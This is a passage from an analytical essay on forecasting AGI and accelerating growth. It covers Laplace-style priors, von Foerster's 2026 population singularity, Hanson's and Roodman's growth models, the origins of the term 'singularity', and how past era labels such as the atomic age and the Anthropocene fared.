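| 1950, Alan Turing's paper on machine intelligence | 76 | 11% |
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 12% |
| 2012, a breakthrough in image recognition by neural networks | 14 | 40% |

The unit of trial can matter too. Replacing years with months barely changes the result for 2026, which remains about 12%. But in 1956, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year with yearly trials and a 92% chance (12/13) with monthly trials. Nobody should have been that confident, so the rule's starting assumption must be wrong for a problem this hard.

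The result for 2026 can also change if the trials are units of research instead of time. Suppose the next ten years contain as much AI research as all previous years combined. If each year of one researcher's work is a trial, the number of trials will double, and Laplace's rule gives about a 50% chance of success. Alternatively, each 1% increase in total research could be a trial. Doubling the total then takes about 70 trials. If research since 1956 has raised the total a thousandfold, there have been about 694 trials, and the chance falls to 9%.

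Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy tried to fix the rule's starting assumption in *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021). Davidson first asked how likely success would have seemed in the first year, judging from how often people had achieved other ambitious research goals. He favoured about 1 in 300, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If f is the first-year chance, the rule becomes

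m/(n + m + 1/f − 1)

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's original rule. With f at 1/300, the chance of AGI within ten years of 2026 is 10/379, or 2.6%. Davidson's plausible range for f gives results from 0.9% to 5.6%. The start date now matters much less, since counting from 1843 gives 2.0% and counting from 2012 gives 3.1%. But the result depends more on f, and choosing f requires judging which other goals resemble AGI.

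Davidson also used trials based on research effort and computing power, which have both grown quickly, and these versions gave higher probabilities. After weighing the versions, he put the chance of AGI at about 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100. He meant these figures as a starting point for someone who had not yet considered how AI was progressing.

The same caution applies to Laplace's rule. Counting from 1956, it gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2050, compared with the 40% implied by the expert panel's answers in 2026. The experts had seen what current systems could do, while the rule counts 2026 only as another year without AGI. A prior alone can show that someone who gives AGI a 0.01% or a 95% chance within ten years needs strong evidence, but it can't settle a dispute between people who say 10% and 40%, because reasonable choices of start date and of what counts as a trial give answers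 across that whole range.

### Fisher and Severini on philosophies of history

If neither logic nor a simple prior can settle when AGI will arrive, people must draw on other beliefs. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that these are mostly beliefs about history. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to arrive and change society profoundly, and sceptics, who doubt that AI will change society that much. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil think the change is inevitable, while weak ones such as Nick Bostrom think it is likely. Weak sceptics offer rival long-range forecasts, while strong sceptics doubt that anyone can make useful ones.

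Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone in the debate must take a position on three questions: whether a machine can be intelligent and we could recognise it, what span of time is suitable for technological predictions, and whether innovation will accelerate, stay steady or stagnate.
2. Science cannot prove any of the possible answers.
3. Therefore, the debate depends more on philosophical views of history and technology than on technical facts.
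4. Therefore, technical experts should not dominate it, and historians, philosophers and political theorists should take part.

Their best example is the long dispute between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil used much of Modis's data but sees exponential progress overall, while Modis sees S-curves, which rise quickly and then level off. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so the same data can fit both views. Kurzweil has said they disagree only about when the curves will flatten.

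Fisher and Severini also doubt that expert surveys avoid this problem. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and instead used surveys to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. But Fisher and Severini suspect that the respondents had already absorbed Vinge's and Kurzweil's ideas. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators, and people who took AGI seriously were probably more likely to reply.

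On the third question, Fisher and Severini contrast the growth of new ideas with the growth of bottlenecks, problems that hold back progress in many areas at once. They cite research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort would have to double in that time to keep progress steady. A sceptic can expect this growth in effort to become unsustainable, while a transformationalist can expect AI to do much of the extra research.

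The best objection is that evidence can still bear on a question that cannot be proved either way. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini report that the share of Americans online is now about 92% and still rising. Modis had called the 72% figure notional, but the continued rise still counted against his curve. Similarly, researchers can measure whether AI reduces the cost of new discoveries, which is direct evidence on whether bottlenecks will limit progress.

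Forecasters also seem to change their minds in response to such evidence, as AI researchers did between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Fisher and Severini would have to explain why new AI systems could shift opinion so quickly if the main disagreement were about the philosophy of history. They could answer that people's philosophies determine how they interpret new systems, but the technical facts would still matter.

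The first of the three questions also matters less if forecasters define AGI by the work it can do. The philosopher John Searle argued that a machine could not have a mind merely by running a program. Even if he was right, a machine without real understanding could still do the work and transform the economy.

Fisher and Severini say that transformationalists face a heavy burden because they must defend the possibility of machine intelligence, the use of long-run historical patterns and continued exponential progress. This is a good argument against certainty but a much weaker one against a moderate probability. Someone who gave three necessary conditions chances of 90%, 60% and 50%, each assuming the previous ones held, would put the chance of all three at 27%. Exponential progress also isn't strictly necessary, since steady progress could reach AGI later.

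Their thesis is more convincing for long horizons, where there is still little evidence to show which camp is right. This may be why the specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to persuade one another about AI risk. Both groups' views of the distant future may have rested on assumptions that no evidence could then test.

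## Growth curves that reach infinity on a date

Some forecasters get a date by treating all of history as one accelerating process. They fit a curve to thousands of years of data on population or output, and the curve rises to infinity within a few decades. Population can't become infinite, so these forecasts can't be right as they stand, though some of the curves fit the past closely. The best-known curve reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, which has just passed.

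### How a curve can reach infinity

In exponential growth, the growth rate stays the same no matter how large the quantity gets. A population growing by 1% a year doubles about every 69 years and is finite at every date. In *hyperbolic growth*, the growth rate rises with size:

dy/dt = a·y^(1+b)

Here y is the size, and a and b are constants above zero. The growth rate, which is the yearly increase divided by y, is a·y^b. Dividing both sides by y^(1+b) and integrating gives

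y^(−b) = y₀^(−b) − abt

where y₀ is the size at the start. The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at

t* = y₀^(−b)/(ab)

At that moment y is infinite. If g is the growth rate at the start, the formula simplifies to t* = 1/(bg). With b at 1 and a starting rate of 1%, y becomes infinite after 100 years. The first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25 and the one after that 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century.

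### Von Foerster's date

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gave a reason why the human population might grow like this. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their population grows more slowly as the bottle fills. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming hunger and other dangers and so grow faster.

They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

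N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is 1/b, so b is about 1.01. The estimates typically differed from the curve by 7%. The date was uncertain by 5.5 years either way, far too much to justify naming a day. The 0.87 of a year in the date falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
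| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 |

The last actual figure comes from HeadTopics' *Weltuntergang 2026*.

Von Foerster and his colleagues also claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, using the population figures available to them. This claim compares those predictions with the 1960 estimate rather than with anything that happened, so it isn't a successful hindcast, and all of the predictions would have been wrong.

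### When and why the fit broke

Writers date the formula's failure anywhere from the 1960s to after 2000, depending on what they measure. The growth rate was the first measure to diverge. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020). The growth rate in the formula is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the formula reaches infinity. That rate passed 2.1% in 1979 and reached 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. From 1980 at the latest, population was therefore growing more slowly than the formula required.

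Total population took longer to fall behind the formula, because growth in the 1960s had been faster than the formula implied. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found population still ahead in 1994, about halfway to the date, but SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says it began falling behind around 1993. Anyone checking only the totals would have missed the slowdown in growth for more than a decade.

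Until then, hyperbolic growth consistently beat conventional projections, which repeatedly came out too low in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the economist Javier Birchenall, whose October 2026 essay is the subject of Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). In 1962 the demographer Harold Dorn said the forecast would set a record for "the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), but demonstrating it took about thirty years.

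Critics did have one conclusive argument that von Foerster's curve would fail by the spring of 2025, whatever people did. A population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. On the curve, each doubling takes about half the time remaining until the population reaches infinity, so the doubling time would have dropped below nine months that spring.

It failed much earlier because the link between prosperity and births reversed. For most of history, better farming led to more people and hardly raised living standards. In the last century or so, people in most of the world have become richer and had fewer children. Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook temporary features of the time for permanent ones. Someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated the trends since the start of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

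### Whether the authors meant it

According to the paper's subtitle, population will approach infinity *if* it keeps growing as it has for two thousand years. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the prediction and was using it to attract attention. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, adds that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never publicly admitted to joking. When *Science* sent him a letter about the paper, he wrote a withering reply, then had to revise it at the last minute after learning that the letter was a joke.

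The forecast can't be wrong if it is read as a conditional, since any population that stays on the curve will reach the end of it. But the paper also contained claims that could be wrong. Von Foerster and his colleagues were confident that technology would go on feeding everyone for at least three more generations, which has held up far better than Paul Ehrlich's prediction of mass famine in the 1970s. They also wanted governments to stabilise the population by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and the rate is now slightly below that.

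### New curves for the same data

Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve with data up to 2023. When b is 1, a graph of 1/N against time is a straight line that hits zero on the date of infinity, so departures from the curve are easy to see. The data follow such a line only from about 1700 to 2000, and if extended, the line would reach zero in 2030. Growth was also accelerating before 1700, but along a much flatter line. The close fit over two thousand years hid this change of pace. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) also finds that the hyperbola describes most of the industrial era well, but that population has followed a different pattern for the last six decades.

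The date was never well determined, because a small change in the exponent can make up for a change of decades in the date. According to Yakovenko, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the date of infinity and found a suitable exponent for each (0.88, 1.01 and 1.14).

Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline. That forecast may already be failing, since the population is about 8.3 billion four years before the peak. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than the United Nations'. Even so, the UN expects around 10 billion people by 2100, well above Yakovenko's peak.

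### Hanson's growth modes

Once people stopped having more children as they grew richer, population no longer showed how fast human abilities were growing. Economists who study long-run acceleration therefore prefer world output. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that output from the year 1 to 1973 also followed a hyperbola. Output was inversely proportional to the square of the time left until the curve reaches infinity, which corresponds to a b of one half.

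The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper revised in 2000, argued that a hyperbola is the wrong shape. The best one reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by 10% on average. A combination of three exponentials missed by only 1.7%:

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Start of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
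| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If another mode brought a similar jump, output would double every one to three weeks. Hanson estimated the arrival date by assuming the industrial mode would last through as much growth as an earlier one had. Depending on which earlier mode he chose and how he measured its growth, he got 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120.

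Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. A version with four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and output actually grew 37-fold. The three-mode version, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth.

Growth since then has not matched the three-mode version either. Its parameters imply growth of about 5% a year in 2000, rising to 5.5% by 2020 as industry gradually replaced farming. The world economy actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. The forecast of a new mode also rests on just two past transitions in world output, plus a comparison with the growth of animal brains. In a later abstract, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change within the next century.

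A sequence of modes need not reach infinity. Hanson described the early population hyperbolas as warnings against taking a model too literally. He left open how many still faster modes might follow the next one, but thought that growth would very likely reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades after that. The choice between the two shapes still affects what a forecaster should expect, because growth on a hyperbola speeds up continuously and gives some warning, while with separate modes the growth rate can stay flat for centuries and then jump. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* treats it as undisputed that growth has been far faster since the industrial revolution than before, but leaves open which of these patterns produced the change.

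### Roodman's random histories

David Roodman of Open Philanthropy asked whether infinity was only one possible outcome. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he added random shocks to the hyperbolic equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention could shift the whole later path. He fitted this model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, then simulated thousands of possible futures from 2019.

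The shocks barely changed the conclusion. The chance that output would never become infinite was about 1 in 10⁶⁹, and the median date of infinity was 2047, give or take 16 years. These figures assume the equation is right, which is the main thing in doubt. They measure only the model's randomness and the uncertainty in its parameters.

The model tends to explode because of how it treats technology, as an example from Roodman shows. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it doubles all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills would double output, and twice the technology doubles it again, to four units. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples, and output rises ninefold to 36. This doesn't happen in standard growth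 models because technology in them improves at a fixed rate, however much people invest in it.

Roodman reports where his model fits badly. When he fitted it to earlier data and forecast each later data point in turn, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 came out above the 90th percentile of the simulations. All four data points since 1990 fell at low percentiles. If we ignore the shocks and use his estimate of 0.55 for b, output reaches infinity in 2047 only if it was growing at 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year, in 2019. Starting from the actual 3.7%, which reflects the recent slowdown, moves the date to about 2068.

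The ancient data are also much weaker than the smooth curve suggests. The figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by an estimated subsistence level of $400 each. For most of the period, the output figures are little more than rough population estimates converted to dollars.

### Kurzweil's milestones

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted milestones instead of totals, from the origin of life to the personal computer, with the time since each event on one axis and the time until the next event on the other. On logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps between events shrinking towards the present. He did not expect anything to become literally infinite, and he based his 2045 date for the singularity on trends in computing power, not on these charts.

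An older example shows how such a series produces a date. In 1947 the French writer François Meyer listed four upswings in human development, which Roodman gives as 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750. Each gap is about 40% of the one before. If the gaps kept shrinking at that rate, the next upswings would come around 2010 and 2110, and infinitely many would have happened by about 2180. If Meyer had ended the list with the printing press, around 1450, instead of 1750, the last gap would be only 21% of the previous one, and at that rate the series would end in the 1540s.

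Modis, Kurzweil's opponent in the dispute over S-curves, objected that choosing milestones is a matter of judgment. Other critics, including the biologist PZ Myers and the writer Kevin Kelly, argued that people divide recent history more finely than the distant past. A list of four milestones, from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, has gaps of 9,000, 900 and 90 years. The gaps shrink towards the year the list was made, so in a list made the same way in 1800, they would have shrunk towards 1800.

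Kurzweil responded by combining fifteen lists from different sources, such as encyclopaedias and museums. This makes it less likely that he picked events to suit his theory, but it doesn't remove the bias, because modern authors drew up all the lists and probably share the same view of what is recent and important. A better test would be to collect lists published in 1800 and 1900 and see whether their milestones also crowd together just before publication. This objection doesn't apply to the population and output curves, because they don't depend on anyone's judgment of which events were historic.

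### Reading a fitted infinity

When a growth model predicts infinity on a particular date, the only certain conclusion is that the model must stop working before then. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) makes this point mathematically by deriving von Foerster's hyperbola as an approximation that holds only while the feedback from population size is weak. The feedback is strong close to the date, so the approximation is least reliable where the curve is steepest.

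Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could either surge or collapse. When he added natural resources to a simulation, growth exploded until it used them up, and then output fell. He considers AI the most likely cause of a surge. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) argues that more people once meant more inventors, until slower population growth broke the loop, and that AI might repair it by letting money buy researchers. According to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), standard economic models typically predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour very effectively, because machines then produce the output that pays for more machines.

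The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* replies that this result depends on a knife-edge assumption. Suppose machines do all the work and output is proportional to K^α, where K is the capital stock. Output goes to infinity if α is above 1, but if α is even slightly below 1, returns diminish and growth eventually slows.

The objection is sound, but an α just above 1 would not mean much either. If people invest a fixed share of output, capital follows the hyperbolic equation with b equal to α − 1. At a starting growth rate of 4%, an α of 1.01 puts infinity 2,500 years away, and an α of 1.55 puts it 45 years away. The important question is therefore how far returns to scale exceed 1 once machines can do most work. Nobody can infer that from Stone Age population estimates, and the answer also depends on whether land, energy or some task only people can do limits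 the rest.

People can check a forecast of infinity against the growth it implies for earlier years. If world output was growing by 3.7% a year in 2019 and b is 0.55, output should double by about 2035, when growth should be 5.4% a year. The conventional view, as Roodman summarises it, is that growth will settle at 2.5% or less during this century.

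## How eras get their names: the singularity and earlier labels

People who expect runaway growth often call the result "the singularity". The word suggests a curve that reaches infinity, but few people who use it mean that, and the texts that made it popular forecast several different things. Earlier era labels, such as "the atomic age" and "the post-industrial society", are ambiguous in the same way. One can compare the labels by when people coined them relative to the change, what they predicted under them, and what happened.

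### From an obituary to a date

Histories of the word "singularity" in this sense usually start with an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology. Progress appeared to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam didn't say when they spoke or which of them chose the word, and he gave no date for the singularity. Ulam (1957) had told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that his first draft of the obituary was "written in haste".

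In mathematics, a function takes almost every possible value near an essential singularity, however close one gets to it, rather than simply heading for infinity. Nobody can now establish whether the two men meant the phrase technically, but if they did, it describes an unpredictable future better than it describes infinite growth.

Later writers claimed more than Ulam reported. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, treats the words as von Neumann's own and takes them to mean that progress is exponential, though Ulam mentioned only acceleration. Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, says von Neumann adapted the term in 1958, but he died in 1957. Ulam also gave a reason not to rely too heavily on von Neumann's predictions. Von Neumann had been remarkably good at forecasting events before and during the Second World War, but he then thought another calamity was extremely likely almost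 immediately, and it didn't come.

The statistician I. J. Good (1962) proposed a mechanism in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He suggested first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby but had spent only a million of them on human forms, so he reasoned that the later steps should be comparatively easy. People could then educate a machine as able as the baby Newton, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. An "explosive development in science" would follow, faster than any before it. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

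Three years later, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form, still without calling the result a singularity:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
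4. Therefore, there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The last step also assumes something about how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose each one leads, on average, to 0.9 further improvements of the same size. A single improvement then results in ten, including the first (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), and the process dies out. If the average is 1.1, the process keeps growing until it reaches some physical limit. Even if machines are better than people at design, the average could be below 1, because the next improvement may also be harder to find.

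Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, in a passage that Vinge later quoted. Vinge applied the word "singularity" to Good's idea. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes his January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine, which compares the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. In his 1993 essay, Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have had normal progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would merely have more technical riches than they could absorb.

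Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He said that if he was wrong, hardware improvements would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. Computing power has kept growing.

This forecast is better than most, but the event it predicts is less definite than it looks. Vinge allowed for four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought that even in 1993, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. On a lenient reading, a scientist working with today's AI could already qualify, but a strict reading requires a machine that surpasses people generally, and the forecast has four years left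 for that to happen.

Kurzweil changed the meaning again. He defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is irreversibly transformed. He expected people to merge with their machines, whereas Good had expected machines to leave them behind. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he arrived at 2045:

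1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
2. By 2030, the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing.
3. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second. One year's new computers will then match all human brains, since 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶.
4. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. One year's new computers will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

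Kurzweil placed the singularity at the fourth step because he didn't think the third was a profound enough change. AI Impacts points out that it is unclear why the threshold should be a billion. If the price of computing fell at a steady rate between 2032 and 2045, a threshold of a thousand would put the singularity in about 2036. The date therefore depends on Kurzweil's choice of threshold as well as the trend in hardware.

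*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) lists several of these dates, along with one from a 1996 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021. Yudkowsky had marked the article "obsolete" by the time Chalmers wrote.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | Explosive development in science | 1978 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Did not happen |
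| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity | By 2021 | Wrong, and withdrawn |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Open |

Chalmers was more cautious. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

### One word, several claims

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) found nine meanings of "singularity" in use. The three main groups are accelerating change, a limit on prediction, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. One of the rarer meanings, almost the reverse of the popular one, is the moment when progress is fastest and starts to slow down.

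One of these claims can be true without the others. In one of Sandberg's models, machines overtake people without any acceleration. Human intelligence stays constant, while machine intelligence grows linearly, as a + bt. Suppose that people score between 96 and 104 on some scale, and that machines start at 10 and gain 2 points a year. Machines need 43 years to reach the bottom of the human range and only four more to reach the top. Anyone who pays little attention to differences below the human level will see a sudden leap, even though the machines improved at the same rate throughout.

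Change can also accelerate without making the future unpredictable. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky argued that three ideas about the singularity support one another in their modest forms but tend to conflict in their strong ones. If technology follows smooth curves, forecasters can extend today's trend in computing to 2099. That contradicts both the claim that nobody can predict anything after superhuman AI and the claim that such an AI would speed up progress well beyond that trend.

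An intelligence explosion need not reach infinity either. Chalmers distinguishes it from a "speed explosion", in which AI systems design the processors they run on. If designers need two years of their own working time to double processor speed, the first doubling takes two calendar years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. As in hyperbolic growth, infinitely many doublings then fit into a limited time, here four years. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can reach infinity on a date only if the time needed for each round of improvement rapidly approaches zero. If making a new chip always takes at least a month, four years allow at most 48 rounds, so growth stays finite.

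Chalmers uses "singularity" for an intelligence explosion, whether or not it comes with a speed explosion or infinite growth. His version of the argument also uses a timescale of centuries rather than decades. A singularity in his sense could therefore happen in 2150, long after Kurzweil's prediction of 2045 had failed. Technology might also be changing very fast in 2045 even if no machine is more intelligent than people, and Kurzweil's defenders and critics could then each claim to have been right.

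### The atomic age and the space age

People named the atomic age within weeks of its beginning. A paperback called *The Atomic Age Opens* appeared in August 1945, the month Hiroshima was bombed. William Laurence of the *New York Times* reported in September that the age had begun at 5:30 on the morning of 16 July, when the first bomb exploded in New Mexico. The name was justified as a description of warfare, but it also suggested that atomic energy would transform ordinary life. In 1945, no reactor had yet supplied a home with electricity.

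Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the most famous promise of this kind. In September 1954 he told a meeting of science writers that it was not too much to expect that "our children" would have electricity at home "too cheap to meter". He also expected them to know of great regional famines only from history and to live far longer than their parents.

People still argue about whether Strauss meant fission, the splitting of heavy atoms that powers ordinary reactors, or fusion, the joining of light atoms. His son and his biographer Richard Pfau held that he meant fusion, on which the commission was then doing secret research. Thomas Wellock, a historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found no evidence in Strauss's papers that the speech was secretly about fusion. The science writers in the audience would in any case have had fission in mind.

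The dispute affects how we judge the nuclear industry more than how we score Strauss, whose electricity forecast failed on either reading. Fission plants have not made electricity too cheap to meter, fusion plants have not yet supplied any commercially, and the children of 1954 are now in their seventies or older. His forecast about famine did better. Famines still occur, but deaths from them have fallen greatly. American life expectancy has risen from about 70 to about 79, but his phrase "far longer" is too vague to judge whether that is enough.

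In the early 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the country had just over 100 that year. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at around 17% in the 1990s and is now about 9%.

The space age got its name before it began. The British aviation writer Harry Harper published *Dawn of the Space Age* in 1946, 11 years before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Harper's title was therefore a real forecast, and people did reach space. But it gave no destination or date, and many of the hopes people later attached to the phrase were more ambitious. In 1969 a group led by the US vice-president, Spiro Agnew, set out options for landing people on Mars in the 1980s. These plans depended on money that didn't come. NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than 4% in 1966 to about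 1% in 1975. Nobody has yet landed on Mars, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972.

Satellites, through weather forecasts, navigation and communications, have mattered more to daily life than astronauts. Someone who expected the space age to change the world was right in a way, but would have been wrong to prepare for life on other planets.

### Bell's society and Schwab's revolution

The sociologist Daniel Bell made a much more careful attempt in *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society: A Venture in Social Forecasting* (1973). He predicted that the new society would emerge over the next 30 to 50 years, which put its arrival between 2003 and 2023. He expected most people to work in services instead of producing goods, professional and technical workers to become the leading class, and theoretical knowledge to become the main source of innovation.

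The label "post-industrial" does not by itself specify what kind of society would follow the industrial one. Arthur Penty, an English socialist, wrote about a "post-industrial state" in 1917, and he hoped for a return to small craft workshops.

Bell's forecast about employment came true. Services now provide roughly 80% of American jobs, while manufacturing's share has fallen from about a quarter to less than a tenth. But by Bell's account, more than half of American workers were already in services before 1960, so his success is another case of extending a measured trend.

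The forecasts about power and institutions did less well. Bell expected universities to replace the business firm as society's central institution. When he wrote, businesses paid for a little over 40% of American research and development, and they now pay for about 75%. The sociologist Jonathan Gershuny also questioned what the employment figures meant, arguing in *After Industrial Society?* (1978) that households were often buying goods to replace services, such as washing machines instead of laundries. A growing share of service jobs therefore doesn't show that people have come to depend less on manufactured goods.

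Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, announced a new era while it was supposedly beginning. *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016) groups AI, robotics, biotechnology and other fields as a successor to the revolutions of steam, electricity and computing. Schwab argued that the new changes were too fast, too broad and too far-reaching to be a continuation of the computer revolution.

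Ian Moll, a South African education researcher, disagrees. In *The Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, he argues that most of these technologies do continue the computer revolution, and that others had been announcing a fourth one for decades. The historian Harry Elmer Barnes did so in 1948 because of atomic energy and very fast aircraft. In the 1980s the economist Walt Rostow used the phrase for microelectronics, lasers and genetic engineering. The label isn't very informative if it fits each new set of inventions equally well.

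Schwab's book did contain something more testable. In 2015 the World Economic Forum asked more than 800 executives and experts which of 21 "tipping points" would occur by 2025. Several are now easy to judge:

| Expected by 2025 | Respondents who expected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An implantable mobile phone on sale | 82% | None on sale |
| 90% of people with regular internet access | 79% | About three-quarters |
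| Driverless cars making up 10% of cars on US roads | 78% | Far below 1% |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 76% | None |
| More trips worldwide in shared cars than private ones | 67% | Not close |

The percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities, so they can't be given Brier scores. Even so, large majorities were wrong on all five. Respondents did better on the first robotic pharmacist in the United States, which 87% expected, but a hospital in San Francisco had already opened a robotic pharmacy in 2011. The internet forecast was the nearest of the five misses and the one that most closely followed an existing trend.

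### Names that came afterwards

The "industrial revolution" is the model for many of these labels, but the name became standard only long after the change began. Historians usually date its start in Britain to about 1760. French writers were using the phrase by the early nineteenth century, and Friedrich Engels used it in 1845. It became common in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures were published in 1884, when more than a century of evidence was available.

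Historians kept arguing about the industrial revolution even with hindsight. In the 1980s the economic historian Nicholas Crafts sharply lowered the estimates of British growth during the period, and Rondo Cameron called the term a misnomer. David Cannadine found that historians' accounts had changed with the economic worries of their own time. In the 1950s and 1960s, for instance, when governments wanted to know how poor countries could grow, historians tended to describe the industrial revolution as the first case of economic growth. Naming an era afterwards is safer because the name describes something that has happened, but the people who use it still choose what to emphasise.

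The Anthropocene is unusual because a scientific body had rules for deciding whether to accept it. The chemist Paul Crutzen and the biologist Eugene Stoermer proposed the name in 2000 for a period in which people have become a major force in the Earth's geology. Formally, it would have ended the Holocene, the epoch that began about 11,700 years ago. A new epoch needs a boundary that geologists can identify around the world, with a reference point in one particular layer of rock, sediment or ice. The proposal then has to win 60% of the vote at successive levels:

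1. **The Anthropocene Working Group**, set up in 2009, prepared the case. In 2019 its members voted 29 to 4 for a unit starting in the mid-twentieth century. They later chose the mud of Crawford Lake in Canada as the reference point, with a start in 1952, when plutonium from hydrogen bomb tests began to show clearly.
2. **The Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy**, which covers the last 2.6 million years, voted in early 2024. Four members were in favour, 12 were against and two abstained.
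3. **The International Commission on Stratigraphy** would have voted next if the proposal had passed.
4. **The International Union of Geological Sciences** would then have had to ratify it.

The subcommission's chair, Jan Zalasiewicz, and one of its vice-chairs said the vote had broken the rules. The union upheld the result that March.

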